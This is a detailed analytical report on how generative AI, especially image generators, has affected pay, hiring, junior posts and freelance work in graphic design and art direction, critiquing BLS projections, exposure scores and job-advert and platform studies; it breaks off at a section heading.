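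Image generators are not a plausible cause of most of the fall in art directors' real pay. According to Adobe, that pay had dropped below its 2015 level by 2016 and kept falling. Adjusted with the same price index, it had fallen about 6.5 percent by 2024, then rose just under 1 percent in the year to May 2025. Designers' real pay stayed slightly above its 2015 level until 2020, then fell during a period of high inflation.

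The gap in median pay follows a similar pattern. Art directors earned 91 percent more than graphic designers in 2015, 81 percent more in 2023 and 82 percent more in 2025. The gap narrowed before the tools could have had much effect and has hardly changed since.

Adobe also reports that real pay for web and digital interface designers rose 17.8 percent, but its 2015 figure is for web developers, the predecessor category. The gain is 5 percent if that figure is compared with 2025 pay for web developers, about $92,640. Neither comparison is exact, because the old category covered some of the work of both jobs.

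A median can also rise when nobody gets a raise. If five designers earn $40,000, $50,000, $60,000, $70,000 and $80,000, their median salary is $60,000. If the two lowest-paid lose their jobs, the median for the remaining three is $70,000.

The loss of lower-paid jobs could explain all of designers' latest pay rise. Their median pay rose 2.7 percent in the year that 7.7 percent of their jobs disappeared. If all the lost jobs had paid less than the median, the new median would be at about the old 54th percentile. Judging by the spread of designers' pay in 2023, that shift could raise the median by as much as 5 percent. There is no direct evidence that the lowest-paid jobs went first, but a steady median in a shrinking occupation is only weak evidence that the people still in it are doing well.

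OEWS collects no pay data from the self-employed, so its median pay for art directors covers well under half of the occupation and would not change if freelance day rates collapsed.

### What the projections assume

The Bureau of Labor Statistics issues new ten-year projections every year, and its outlook for graphic design jobs has worsened. It projected growth of 3.3 percent for 2022 to 2032, from 270,900 jobs to 279,800, according to O*NET OnLine's *Arkansas Employment Trends*. Its projection for 2024 to 2034 was 2.1 percent growth. For 2025 to 2035, WageDex lists a 1.7 percent decline. Projected growth for art directors is 4.2 percent in both of the latest sets, compared with an average of 3.5 percent for all occupations in the newest one.

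The earliest of these projections showed designers' jobs increasing from 2022, but the Bureau's own count for 2024 was 265,900, about 5,000 below the projection's 2022 starting figure.

The new projections are also mild compared with recent changes. If the number of designers falls by 1.7 percent and the number of art directors grows by 4.2 percent, the number of designers per art director will fall by about 6 percent in ten years. Among employees, that ratio fell by 12 percent in the year to May 2025 alone. The projected decline in designers starts from the 2025 level, so it comes on top of that year's losses.

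This caution follows from the method. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace, and warns that if progress is much faster, its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results." The Bureau also assumes full employment in the final year, so in these projections AI can move jobs from one occupation to another but can't leave the economy short of jobs. The Bureau considered allowing for faster productivity growth in some industries than in others, but decided against it because it lacked the data.

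Staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics do adjust projections for individual occupations when they find convincing evidence of a lasting change. The Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* says this research covered image and video generation as well as language models, and that arts and design was among the fields with the most changes. Some of those changes revised or removed older assumptions, so AI can't account for the whole drop from 2.1 percent growth to a 1.7 percent decline. The news release says only that generative AI "may limit demand for some jobs" in the wider arts, design and media group.

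The 2024 to 2034 edition projects that art directors' move from print to online advertising, video and internet design will sustain demand for them, a reason that has little to do with AI. That may be right, but it doesn't address whether image generators let art directors work with fewer colleagues or let clients do without an art director.

Careers websites often quote projected openings, which sound more encouraging than projected growth. WageDex lists 12,200 openings a year for art directors, but about 95 percent of them replace people who change occupation or leave work, and only 590 a year come from growth. Graphic design is expected to lose jobs, but it still has 16,000 projected openings a year.

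Projections describe a possible future under stated assumptions, so they are not evidence of what AI has already done. They also don't independently support the job counts, because the Bureau builds them from data up to the base year, including the recent loss of designers' jobs. Citing both the 7.7 percent fall and the newly negative projection as signs of decline therefore partly counts the same fall twice.

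### How the Bureau scores exposure to AI

With its August 2026 projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a table that classifies the AI exposure of each of 831 occupations as low, moderate, high or very high. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains how the Bureau used five outside sources to assign the categories.

Three of the sources are theoretical. One draws on a survey about how far ten applications of AI relate to the abilities that jobs require. The other two use ratings, some by human experts and some by language models, of whether a language model could cut the time for a task by at least half. The remaining two sources use records of what people did with AI. Anthropic matched conversations and software requests to its Claude models with occupational tasks, and Microsoft similarly matched use of its Copilot assistant with broader work activities.

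The sources use different scales, so the Bureau converts each score to a percentile rank, the share of occupations that scored lower. It estimates the 211 ranks that are missing out of 4,155. For each occupation, it then takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two observed ones. A clustering algorithm groups occupations with similar pairs of medians into the four categories.

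For example, a hypothetical occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90 and observed ranks of 0.40 and 0.60 has a theoretical median of 0.85 and an observed median of 0.50. The algorithm groups it with occupations that have similar medians, where AI could in theory do much of the work but people use it for only a moderate amount.

The method has a serious weakness for design jobs, which the Bureau acknowledges. Most of its sources focus on language and leave out image and video generation. Taking a median makes this worse. Suppose two theoretical sources consider only text and rank illustrators at 0.55 and 0.65, while a third includes image generation and ranks them at 0.99. The median is 0.65, and it would stay there however high the third source ranked them. The usage records don't correct this, because they cover Claude and Copilot and would miss an illustrator's client who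 uses Midjourney.

The theoretical sources are also based on AI no better than that of mid-2023. A category assigned to graphic designers or art directors on this basis reflects their work on emails, briefs and budgets more than their work on pictures. Their jobs could therefore still be at risk even if the category were low, and a high category would not mean that image generators were responsible.

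The categories are also relative, because they use percentile ranks that would stay the same if AI became twice as useful in every occupation. TechInformed counts 206 occupations in the very high group, about a quarter of the total.

Occupations in the same category can also have opposite prospects. TechInformed points out that customer service representatives and web developers are both in the very high group, yet the Bureau projects that customer service jobs will fall 5 percent and web developer jobs will grow nearly 4 percent. Web developers are an awkward example of a safe occupation, though, because OEWS shows that their employment fell 11 percent in the year to May 2025.

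Some reporters have made better use of exposure by comparing it with actual job counts. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026) reports that combined employment in 18 occupations the Bureau had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent. The Daily Herald version of the story adds that, without medical secretaries and assistants, employment in the other 17 fell by 1.6 percent for the second year running.

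There is a fair reason to leave out medical secretaries, since healthcare is booming, but removing this one growing occupation from the list of 18 makes the decline eight times as large. Graphic designers lost jobs almost five times as fast as the remaining 17 occupations, so design did unusually badly even compared with other jobs that people expected AI to affect.

### What employers expect

The World Economic Forum, which surveys employers about how they expect jobs to change over the next five years, is much more pessimistic about graphic design than the Bureau. According to the careers blog Last Job Standing, the Forum's 2023 report listed graphic design as a moderately growing job, and its 2025 report listed it among the fastest declining. The Forum attributed the reversal to generative AI's growing ability to do knowledge work.

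The Bureau published its projection of 2.1 percent growth for designers in the same year. This projection and the Forum's ranking of designers among the fastest-declining jobs contradict each other less than they seem to, because they were made differently. Bureau staff extend past trends and adjust them reluctantly. The Forum collects opinions from managers, who may know their own hiring plans but also read the same news about AI as everyone else. The Forum's ranking also doesn't show how many designers will lose work.

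The Forum's reversal does show that employers' expectations changed sharply in two years. Those expectations could reduce hiring before the software is good enough to justify it. If managers are acting on them, the effect should appear in job advertisements well before it appears in a survey that averages three years of data.

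## Comparing hiring by role and seniority

Adverts for computer graphic artists have fallen far faster than adverts for creative directors, and in Britain the hiring of entry-level graphic designers has fallen twice as fast as hiring in general. These results suggest employers cut production and junior posts first. The evidence for this is mixed, though. Adverts for graphic designers held up much better than adverts for 3D and effects artists, studies of junior posts have conflicting results, and adverts for the jobs most exposed to AI were already falling behind adverts for other jobs before ChatGPT appeared.

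### Adverts for production and direction roles

The most detailed comparison by role comes from Bloomberry, a company that offers data on job postings. It covers nearly 180 million adverts worldwide, dated January 2023 to October 2025 and collected from employers' own websites. Online workers labelled a sample using 650 standard job titles, and a model trained on that sample sorted the rest.

Job adverts overall fell 8 percent in 2025. Adverts for computer graphic artists fell 33 percent, after a 12 percent fall the year before, for a combined fall of 41 percent over the two years. Adverts for photographers and writers each fell 28 percent in 2025, while those for creative directors did better than adverts overall. Across all industries, adverts also fell less for senior jobs, by 1.7 percent for directors and executives, 5.7 percent for managers and 9 percent for staff below them.

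Bloomberry concludes that creative "execution" jobs are declining while creative leadership jobs are doing fine. Graphic designers don't fit this pattern well, because most of them are in production roles, yet Bloomberry groups them with creative directors among the jobs for which demand has not dropped much. It attributes this to the time designers spend interpreting clients' feedback. That may be right, but if jobs are sorted into execution and strategy after seeing which ones survived, the explanation will always fit the results.

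The 33 percent figure is also weak evidence about people who lay out brochures, because the study's "computer graphic artists" are technical artists, 3D artists and visual effects artists, who work largely in games and film. Its discussion gives no separate result for art directors, and creative directors are a poor substitute because they usually rank higher.

Adverts for corporate compliance specialists fell 29 percent and those for sustainability specialists fell 28 percent. Bloomberry attributes both falls to weaker regulation, so a steep fall alone does not show that AI is the cause. In sustainability, adverts for directors fell even faster than those for specialists, so senior posts are not always safer.

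Percentage changes are hard to interpret without the underlying numbers, as one reader complained in a forum thread that frontpage reproduces. Suppose employers post 2,000 adverts for creative directors and 40,000 for graphic designers. A 5 percent rise in creative director adverts would add 100 openings, while an 8 percent fall in graphic designer adverts would remove 3,200. Even if the growth in direction roles is real, it would offer few openings to laid-off designers.

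The adverts give a more favourable picture of graphic design work than the American job counts, which show a 7.7 percent fall in the year to May 2025. One reason may be that advert counts measure how many people employers say they want to hire, so they miss redundancies.

### Adobe's 8 percent rise

Adobe's *How AI Is redistributing creative work* (2026) reports that US job adverts for creative professionals rose 8 percent between September 2025 and April 2026, from about 10,500 to 11,300. Adobe interprets this rise, together with its surveys, as a sign that AI is redistributing creative work rather than replacing creative workers.

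The two counts came from different sources. For September, researchers collected about 28,000 adverts mentioning creative software from Indeed, Behance and Dribbble. Indeed then changed its policy, so for April they used about 25,000 adverts gathered by the data company Revelio Labs. The increase is 800 adverts. It would disappear if one in fourteen adverts in the April count were there only because of the new source and sorting method. September and April are also different points in the hiring year, and two dates aren't enough to distinguish a seasonal change from a trend.

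The rise in adverts asking for AI skills, from 10 to 15 percent, spans the same break. Art directors made up 5 percent of the April adverts that required these skills, or roughly 85 adverts, and graphic designers made up 11 percent, or about 185. Adobe describes these jobs as existing roles with AI skills added to the requirements. The adverts are therefore evidence that tasks are changing in both production and direction roles, but there are too few to show which is changing faster.

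Even if the 8 percent rise is accurate, it doesn't contradict the fall that Bloomberry found, because the period it covers begins about when Bloomberry's ends. Hiring could have fallen through most of 2025 and recovered a little the following spring.

### Who sells what, and what adverts miss

Several of these publishers have a commercial interest in their findings. Bloomberry and LinkUp, another job-data company, benefit when striking changes in job adverts attract attention. Adobe sells both design software and image generators, and it gains if designers believe that AI will shift their work rather than eliminate it, though it does disclose the change of source that undermines its headline. These interests are a reason to check the methods before repeating the conclusions, but not to discard the figures.

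Some adverts never lead to a hire, because the employer changes its mind or was only testing the market. Bloomberry argues that these matter little when comparing growth between job titles, but that holds only if their share of all adverts stays constant. Suppose employers place 100 adverts one year and fill 80 of the jobs, then place 92 the next year and fill 62. Adverts fall 8 percent, but hires fall 22.5 percent.

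Counts of job adverts can also miss junior creative jobs, and any decline in them, because beginners often approach agencies directly. LBB's *UK Job Markets Cool Down 58% As Entry Level Creatives Lose Hope* describes an art director and a copywriter who delivered their portfolio to employers in a large box. Both were still working in customer service a year after leaving a well-known advertising school.

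Changing titles cause a different error. If a studio stops advertising for a "retoucher" and advertises for an "AI content specialist" with similar duties, a count by title shows one production job lost and one new job created. Bloomberry's model reduces this problem by also using the job description, but it was trained to categorise jobs from adverts that people had already labelled, and descriptions are changing too. According to the University of the Arts London (UAL, 2026), which looked at creative job adverts collected by Lightcast, employers now expect niche skills much more widely.

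Counting skills instead of job titles avoids the problem of relabelled jobs, but it doesn't measure demand for particular jobs. Creative PEC's *New Research Shows AI is Increasing* (2025), a press release about 168 million British job adverts, concludes that AI is reshaping the need for creativity, not replacing it. But an employer can ask for creativity in a sales manager, so demand for the skill can rise while demand for designers falls.

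The starting date matters most in comparisons with 2022, when post-pandemic hiring was at its height and interest rates had only begun to rise. LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution* shows American listings for customer service staff falling about 30 percent from a peak near 150,000 in early 2022, then levelling off between 100,000 and 115,000. A comparison that started from the later low would show no loss. ADPList, a mentoring platform for designers, describes a similar pattern in design hiring, which reached its lowest point in early 2024, rose slowly and then held steady for most of 2025, still well below the boom of 2021 and 2022. Depending on the starting date, a writer could truthfully say that designer hiring has collapsed or that it has recovered.

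### Testing for an AI effect

*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor-Market Effects of AI?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, is the most careful about causation of the job-advert studies. The economists used American adverts from Lightcast and Anthropic's exposure score, which rates each task by whether AI could do most of it, whether people have been observed using AI for it, and whether that use automates the task or assists a person. They compared adverts for occupations scoring at least 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale with adverts for the rest.

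This is a form of difference-in-differences. The economists set the gap between the two groups to zero in the third quarter of 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and measured it in all other quarters from 2018 to 2025. If AI reduced hiring, the gap should be flat before that date and widen afterwards.

The gap was already widening before 2022. It did not clearly widen faster after ChatGPT's release, and it stopped growing after 2023, when AI use was still spreading. A simple before-and-after comparison would have missed this. For example, if adverts for exposed jobs fell 5 percent relative to other adverts in the year before ChatGPT's release and another 5 percent in the year after, someone who looked only at the second year would blame ChatGPT for a decline that had not sped up.

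The same check applies to other studies. TechTarget's *Is AI replacing jobs?* cites Harvard Business School research in which adverts for automation-prone jobs fell 13 percent in the years after ChatGPT, while adverts for jobs that AI could assist, including creative ones, rose 20 percent. We can't attribute these changes to AI unless we know how adverts for each group were changing before ChatGPT.

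In a working paper summarised by LinkUp, Faezeh Khosravi and Elaine Liu found more of an effect by comparing firms. In advanced economies, the chance that an exposed firm posted any vacancy in a given quarter fell by more than 10 percentage points after ChatGPT's release, and exposed firms moved their remaining adverts towards less routine work. LinkUp calls the paper "independent confirmation" of its findings, but the paper uses LinkUp's data, so any fault in how the company collects adverts would affect both.

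The New York result is weaker evidence about design than about the economy as a whole. Anthropic's score, like the Bureau of Labor Statistics' exposure categories, largely leaves out image generators, so design jobs could fall in the low-exposure group. Losses caused by image generators would then make the measured gap between the groups smaller. Designers are also a tiny part of either group. The study is a good reason to doubt that AI explains the general slump in hiring, but it does not show whether image tools have reduced hiring in design.

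### Junior posts compared with senior ones

The best direct evidence on junior designers comes from the UK government's *A snapshot of entry-level hiring in the UK* (2026), which uses LinkedIn data on both job starts and job advertisements. In April 2026, hiring of entry-level graphic designers was 28 percent lower than a year earlier, while hiring across the economy was 14 percent lower. Hiring fell in 30 of the 38 entry-level occupations with enough hires to measure, and it fell about as much for accountants and software engineers as for designers.

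With all ranks combined, graphic design was not among the weakest occupations, and the authors write that "the weakness is specific to the junior tier." They also say that hiring in the hardest-hit roles is down at every level. Both can be true if hiring of senior designers is also falling, only more slowly. The authors warn that none of this is causal evidence. LinkedIn's members also aren't a representative sample of workers, and designers who find work through their portfolios may not keep a profile up to date.

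Overall, however, British entry-level hiring has fallen in line with the market. It has fallen more than senior hiring in engineering, and less in law and sales. Employers in Britain as a whole are therefore not abandoning beginners, though they may be in graphic design.

The evidence from American job adverts conflicts. Listings that LinkUp tags as entry-level fell about 70 percent, from more than 60,000 in early 2022 to below 20,000 in early 2026. The hiring boom doesn't explain this fall, because the number was still in the mid-50,000s in 2024 and most of the drop came later. But the entry-level tag covers less than 0.3 percent of LinkUp's 7 to 8 million listings, and far more jobs than that must be open to beginners. A change in how employers word their adverts could greatly change such a small count.

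The New York economists instead used Lightcast's division of adverts into junior and senior posts. Liberty Street Economics reports that junior and senior adverts in the highly exposed occupations moved broadly in parallel from 2018 to 2025. If AI were reducing junior hiring the most, junior adverts should have fallen relative to senior ones after 2022, but they did not.

Company payrolls show a different pattern. *No Widespread Displacement...*, an August 2026 paper by Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The figure combines many occupations, so it can't be used as an estimate for young designers.

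Parallel falls in junior and senior adverts can produce this kind of gap between age groups. For example, an industry might hire ten 22-year-olds a year, all of whom stay, so that it always employs 40 people aged 22 to 25. It might also fill 30 experienced posts a year with people moving between its firms. If firms cut both kinds of hiring by 20 percent, after four years the industry has hired only 32 young people, and employment in that age group is down 20 percent. The experienced workers who would have changed firms stay where they are, and nobody in that group loses a job.

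A hiring slowdown therefore hurts beginners most even when employers have no preference for experience. Adverts for exposed jobs were already falling behind those for other jobs before ChatGPT, so some of the payroll gap could come from that slowdown and not from AI doing junior work. The effect on a 22-year-old looking for a design job is the same either way, but a payroll count by age can't show on its own whether software has replaced juniors.

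Marketing departments, which buy and produce a lot of design, tend to favour experienced candidates. AlbanyCEO's *Marketing Jobs* (2026) covers full-time in-house marketing posts in the United States. Listings for these posts fell 8.2 percent in 2025 to 241,749, although more employers were hiring. Entry-level hiring remained weak, while adverts at director level and above rose modestly to nearly 30,000, according to Allwork.Space. Employers increasingly wanted "player-coach" leaders, who do some of the work as well as direct it. Some director posts may therefore include production that a junior used to do, so counting them may overstate how much directing departments need.

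### Young staff in advertising agencies

British agencies have also become less likely to train beginners. Bowler (2026), in *Are junior creative roles really disappearing?*, cites the IPA's agency census, which found that the share of agencies taking graduate trainees fell from 56 to 43.4 percent. Only 13 of 100 job listings in the same article were entry-level. Agency heads dispute that AI is to blame. Because the census figure counts agencies rather than trainees, the number of trainees could have fallen by less than the share suggests if most of the agencies that stopped were small, or by more if a few large networks cut their schemes.

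The blog of Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm, reports a 19.2 percent fall in the number of agency workers aged 25 and under and links it to AI. If the fall took place within one year, agencies would have had to cut hiring sharply or lose young staff through redundancies and resignations. In a stable group of 100 workers aged 22 to 25, about 25 turn 26 each year and 25 newcomers replace them. For the group to shrink by 19 through reduced hiring alone, agencies would have to hire only six newcomers, a cut of about three-quarters. Agency mergers can also cause redundancies, so the fall would not show that AI was the cause, even if the figure is correct.

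IPA's *Supercharging young talent in the AI age* describes the 2025 All In Census of more than 14,000 advertising employees, in which junior staff were the most likely to believe that AI could take over their whole job. They were also the least likely to use generative AI regularly, partly because much entry-level work is hands-on and suits the tools less well. This counts against the common argument that AI now does juniors' tasks. But the census covers only people who still have jobs. If agencies had automated the most repetitive junior posts and removed them, the remaining ones would look hands-on.

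Other employers do blame AI for reducing entry-level roles. In Lancaster University's *Employers call youth worklessness a national crisis*, a survey covering all sectors, 60 percent of large British employers say AI or automation has had this effect, compared with 24 percent of small ones. The large employers' answers are somewhat inconsistent, since only 46 percent say they reduced such roles in the last year, but some may be counting earlier cuts or posts they would otherwise have added. Many design studios are small, so the 24 percent figure may be the better guide to them.

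Australian agencies are more relaxed about AI's effect on junior jobs. An executive at the agency Enigma, quoted in AdNews' *Agencies react to 1% entry-level hiring*, says AI is changing how junior roles operate more than whether they exist, and that new staff learn to work alongside it from their first day. The comment describes how the work is changing and doesn't address how many junior staff Enigma now hires.

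UAL's *Creative Opportunities 2024/25 overview*, however, reports a slight rise in jobs advertised to the university's own students and graduates, to 1,345. The figure covers only one university's job board, which can grow simply because the university persuades more employers to use it.

### D&AD on the loss of training

D&AD, a non-profit that runs design and advertising awards, published two reports in 2026 on what this means for newcomers. The first, *The Cost of the Shortcut*, was sponsored by Shutterstock Studios and appeared in August. It draws on the views of 197 creative leaders. D&AD (2026) summarises its chapter on talent as "The work was the training", arguing that entry-level jobs are disappearing while AI takes over the repetitive tasks juniors used to learn from.

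May (2026), in *D&AD has a stark message for creatives*, quotes the report's examples: layouts, first drafts and mockups. A junior who makes twenty layouts and sees an art director reject eighteen learns something about choosing. If software makes the layouts, the art director still chooses, but the junior may no longer be there to learn from it.

The interviews came to 82 hours in 30 countries, or about 25 minutes per person. They are enough to establish that creative leaders are worried, but not how many junior posts have gone. The report's other evidence, more than 10,000 award entries, concerns the quality of work. Creative Bloq's *Replacing creative jobs with AI could have a hidden cost* (2026) reports that entrants declared some use of AI in 27.6 percent of the entries. Generative AI featured in 56.2 percent of those entries, but in only 44.7 percent of the ones that won awards. This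 fits D&AD's view that human judgement matters, though agencies with better designers may also need generated images less.

One of the report's findings suggests why agencies might cut junior posts. AI has made the work faster, but 70% of agencies haven't changed what they charge, and D&AD says the gain has gone to clients. That makes sense if agencies bill by the hour. For example, at £60 an hour, a set of layouts that took a junior ten hours earned £600. If it now takes four hours, it earns £240. Unless clients order more layouts, the junior no longer brings in enough to cover a salary. According to the report, the agencies doing best charge for decisions and intellectual property instead, which favours people in direction roles.

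D&AD wants agencies to redesign junior jobs around critique, taste and cultural awareness rather than keep the old ones. The second report, on early careers, followed in December. Foley (2026), in *Creative jobs are changing faster than students can prepare for them*, summarizes its message as a need for new ways to prepare young creatives for work.

D&AD has a stake in the subject because it runs programmes for new graduates and wants employers to support them. Its foundation director, Paul Drake, said "Junior roles are collapsing" in Marcomm News' *The Creative Industry is losing its Juniors*, while inviting agencies to its graduate festival. British hiring figures also show a decline. The 28 percent fall for junior designers in a year is severe, but the whole market fell 14 percent, so only part of the drop is specific to them. When Creative Lives in Progress' *Where have all the entry-level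 creative jobs gone?* appeared in December 2025, British vacancies were already at their lowest in a decade, apart from 2020 and 2021.

The claim that juniors can learn judgement only by doing repetitive production is also unproven. Before desktop publishing, designers learned to judge type that other people set. A designer quoted in Design Bridge's *Changing reality of entry level roles* values formal education because it gives people time to "develop taste", which suggests another way to learn. Reviewing generated images all day might teach a beginner to choose well, or it might teach only which mistakes the software tends to make. Finding out would require comparing juniors trained this way with juniors trained through production work, and interviews with people who trained the old way can't provide that comparison.

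### From junior designer to art director

American art directors typically have more than five years' experience, according to figures compiled by Adobe, while graphic designers typically start with a year or less. Employers that cut entry-level posts today could therefore have fewer candidates for direction roles later.

Whether this produces a shortage depends on how many more candidates there are than openings. Suppose an industry hires 1,000 junior designers a year, and 400 of them are still in the trade and ready to direct others five years later. If it needs 250 new art directors a year, it has 150 candidates to spare. Cutting junior hiring by 28 percent would still leave enough candidates, at 288, but cutting it by 40 percent would leave 240, which is 10 too few.

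In general, let *J* be the number of juniors hired each year, *r* the share who stay and qualify, and *N* the number of new art directors needed. A cut of share *c* in junior hiring eventually causes a shortage if

*c* > 1 − *N*/(*rJ*).

In the example, the threshold is 1 − 250/400, or 37.5 percent. If AI also reduced the need for new art directors to 200 a year, the threshold would rise to 50 percent. Employers can also influence *r* by paying designers enough to stay or promoting them sooner. A cut that lasts one year affects only that year's candidates, so a significant shortage requires several years of cuts in a row.

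Official projections point to fewer openings in graphic design but steady demand for art directors. In the projections for 2024 to 2034 that Adobe compiled, graphic design has 20,000 openings a year and art direction has 12,300. In the following edition, the numbers are 16,000 and 12,200, so the ratio of graphic design openings to art direction openings falls from 1.6 to 1.3. This suggests that entry is getting tighter, but it doesn't establish a shortage of future art directors, because not all design openings are for beginners and people also reach art direction from illustration, photography and other work.

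No data yet show a shortage of qualified art directors, and one is unlikely to appear this soon. A junior designer who wasn't hired in 2024 would have reached five years' experience only in 2029. Until then, employers can draw on many experienced people. In 2024 the United States had more than 20 graphic designers, including the self-employed, for each yearly opening in art direction. Layoffs among mid-career designers may even make candidates easier to find for a few years, which would hide the growing problem.

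The first signs of a shortage of art directors should be rising pay relative to designers, longer vacancies, or job adverts that ask for less experience. The pay gap has hardly changed since 2023, and the number of art directors on payrolls had not fallen as of May 2025, so employers were evidently still finding them.

Freelancers can also use the art director title without meeting the five-year requirement. A senior reputation doesn't guarantee work, since top-rated workers on freelance platforms were not protected from the effects of AI. In British advertising, where a graduate can start as an art director, cutting junior posts immediately reduces the number of art directors, and any later shortage would be of creative directors.

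## Measuring the effect on freelance work

Freelance platforms provide the earliest measurements of how image generators affected paid design work. A client who hires by the job can stop hiring as soon as something cheaper appears, while a company with designers on staff may take years to adjust. Most measurements point to a loss for people who make images, but its estimated size varies widely. Jobs per freelancer fell by about 2 percent on one platform, and job posts fell by 17 percent on another. One study found no clear change, and orders rose sharply on a Chinese site for commissioned art. Much of this variation comes from differences in what researchers counted and which other kinds of work they used for comparison.

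### How difference-in-differences works

Suppose clients on a platform post 1,000 design jobs and 1,000 video-editing jobs a month before image generators arrive. A year later they post 850 design jobs and 950 video-editing jobs. Design has lost 150 posts, but video editing, which these tools can't do, has lost 50. If design would also have lost 50 without the tools, the tools account for the other 100:

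(850 − 1,000) − (950 − 1,000) = −100.

The main assumption is that both groups would have followed the same trend without the tools. Nobody can observe this, so researchers check whether the groups followed the same trend in the months before the tools arrived. If clients were already switching to Canva templates, for example, design might have lost 100 posts anyway. The tools would then account for only 50 lost posts, and the calculation would show twice their true effect. Checking earlier months can reveal a difference that had already begun, as when Liberty Street Economics found adverts for exposed jobs falling behind before ChatGPT, but not one that began at the same time as the tools.

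The comparison also assumes that the tools don't affect demand for video editors or competition among them. If designers who lose commissions start bidding for video work, video editors lose jobs too, and the difference between the two groups understates the harm to designers. If clients spend their savings on extra video, editors gain work and the difference overstates the harm.

### Upwork designers in the first year

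Upwork matches clients with freelancers for short, mostly remote projects. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Hui, Reshef and Zhou collected the work histories of about 81,000 Upwork freelancers. They compared people who offered design, image editing or art with people in other occupations, leaving out writers, whom ChatGPT affected separately. They controlled for lasting differences between individuals and for changes that affected everyone in a given month.

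After OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022, image freelancers' monthly jobs fell by 2.1 percent and their monthly earnings by 5.2 percent relative to other freelancers. Allowing for the margin of error, the declines could be anywhere from about 1 to 3 percent for jobs and about 1.5 to 9 percent for earnings. Before the release, jobs and earnings had followed similar trends in the two groups.

The paper's stated period is January 2022 to April 2023, but its image analysis has about 18.5 monthly records per freelancer, more than 16 months can supply. Its chart begins in October 2021, so the data probably do too. Using April 2022 as the dividing line makes the effect look smaller, because only a limited group of testers had DALL-E 2 then and Midjourney didn't open to the public until July. Most clients could use neither tool in the first two months of the "after" period.

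The percentages can be misleading. Most freelancers get no new job in a typical month, and zero has no logarithm, so Hui and colleagues used a similar function that is defined at zero, the inverse hyperbolic sine. They then read the results as percentages, which works well for large numbers but badly for zeros and ones. For example, suppose 24 out of 100 designers have one job each and the rest have none. If two of the 24 lose their job, the number of jobs falls by 8.3 percent. The function turns a one into 0.88 and leaves a zero at zero, so its average falls by only 0.018, which would be read as a 1.8 percent fall.

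Two of the paper's other estimates suggest that the number of jobs fell by more than 2.1 percent. The chance of starting any job in a month fell by 1.4 percentage points, which is about 6 percent of the 24 percent average. Freelancers who did find work took about 1.8 percent fewer jobs. Together these imply that the number of jobs fell by roughly 7 or 8 percent. The earnings figure would change if the researchers measured pay in cents instead of dollars, so it is good evidence that earnings fell but weaker evidence of how much.

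Hui and colleagues also saw only the profiles that were active in April 2023, so their data leave out designers who had already given up and closed their accounts, along with the income they lost. If the tools drove out the people they hurt most, the true effect on the original group is larger than the study's estimate. The data also exclude work outside Upwork, so designers may have earned some of the lost income elsewhere.

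In *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a Brookings summary for a general audience, the researchers report that the losses were still growing six to eight months after the tools appeared. That makes a brief shock unlikely, but it doesn't show where the decline stopped.

### Counting job posts

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, counted clients' job posts instead of measuring freelancers' earnings. They found that posts for image creation fell by 17 percent after image generators arrived. The paper's February 2024 draft covers about 1.2 million fixed-price posts on a large platform between July 2021 and July 2023. It reports the same figure, with falls of 18.49 percent for graphic design and 15.57 percent for 3D modelling.

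These falls are relative to data entry, video and audio jobs, which were also declining. The Decoder corrected its article *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* to make this clear. The 17 percent figure for design posts excludes the decline that design shared with other work, so it isn't the total drop.

The draft reports the average logarithm of weekly posts per country before and after the tools became available, so readers can recalculate the result for graphic design. The last column converts each difference in logarithms to a percentage.

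| Kind of job | Before | After | Change | Fall in graphic design relative to this work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic design | 3.05 | 2.69 | −0.36 | – |
| Data entry | 2.13 | 1.88 | −0.25 | 10% |
| Video services | 1.31 | 1.17 | −0.14 | 20% |
| Audio services | 0.64 | 0.57 | −0.07 | 25% |
| Average of data entry, video and audio | – | – | −0.15 | 19% |

The simple average across the three kinds of work is 19 percent, very close to the published 18.49. The estimate could have ranged from 10 to 25 percent, depending on which kind the researchers had chosen. Audio raises it most, although audio is by far the smallest category, with fewer than one post for every twenty in graphic design.

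The weighting of countries may matter even more. Graphic design's share of all posts on the platform rose from 22.15 to 24.29 percent because posts for writing and software fell faster. The combined share of data entry, video and audio rose from 12.18 to 13.51 percent. For every 100 posts in those three comparison categories, there were 182 design posts before the tools and 180 after, a fall of only 1 percent. The main estimate is 18 percent, probably because it gives each of 61 countries equal weight, so a country with three design posts a week counts as much as one with three hundred. In that case, demand for design fell substantially in the typical country, but on the platform as a whole it hardly fell relative to the comparison categories.

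Demirci and colleagues got similar results with several versions of their method, so the 17 percent figure does not depend on any one version. However, it measures something narrower than most people who quote it assume.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, found no such fall in image work. They mainly studied ChatGPT, and found that posts for the work most exposed to it dropped by about a fifth after its release. In an appendix, they repeated the analysis for image work and found almost no change in posts between July and November 2022, relative to work that has little to do with language models. The margin of error runs from a fall of 8 percent to a rise of 8 percent. For the money clients paid, the range is wider, from a fall of about a third to a rise of 13 percent, so the data don't rule out a severe loss of income.

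Liu and colleagues suggest that image generators may not have been powerful or general enough to affect a wide range of jobs. Clients also had only five months to change their habits. When the researchers extended the data to August 2023 and used ChatGPT's release as the dividing line, the estimate changed to a 5 percent fall, with a margin of error from an 11 percent fall to a 1 percent rise. Both results are compatible with the smaller losses on Upwork but not with a 17 percent drop.

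Demirci and colleagues, whose results conflict with these, may have studied the same site. Neither group names its platform, but one counted 2,712 different skill tags and the other 2,719. If it was the same site, the results differ because of the researchers' choices, not the clients. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of freelancers in Kenya, treats a similar conflict between Liu's and Hui's results as a sign that effects on particular kinds of freelance work are hard to measure.

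### A market where orders rose

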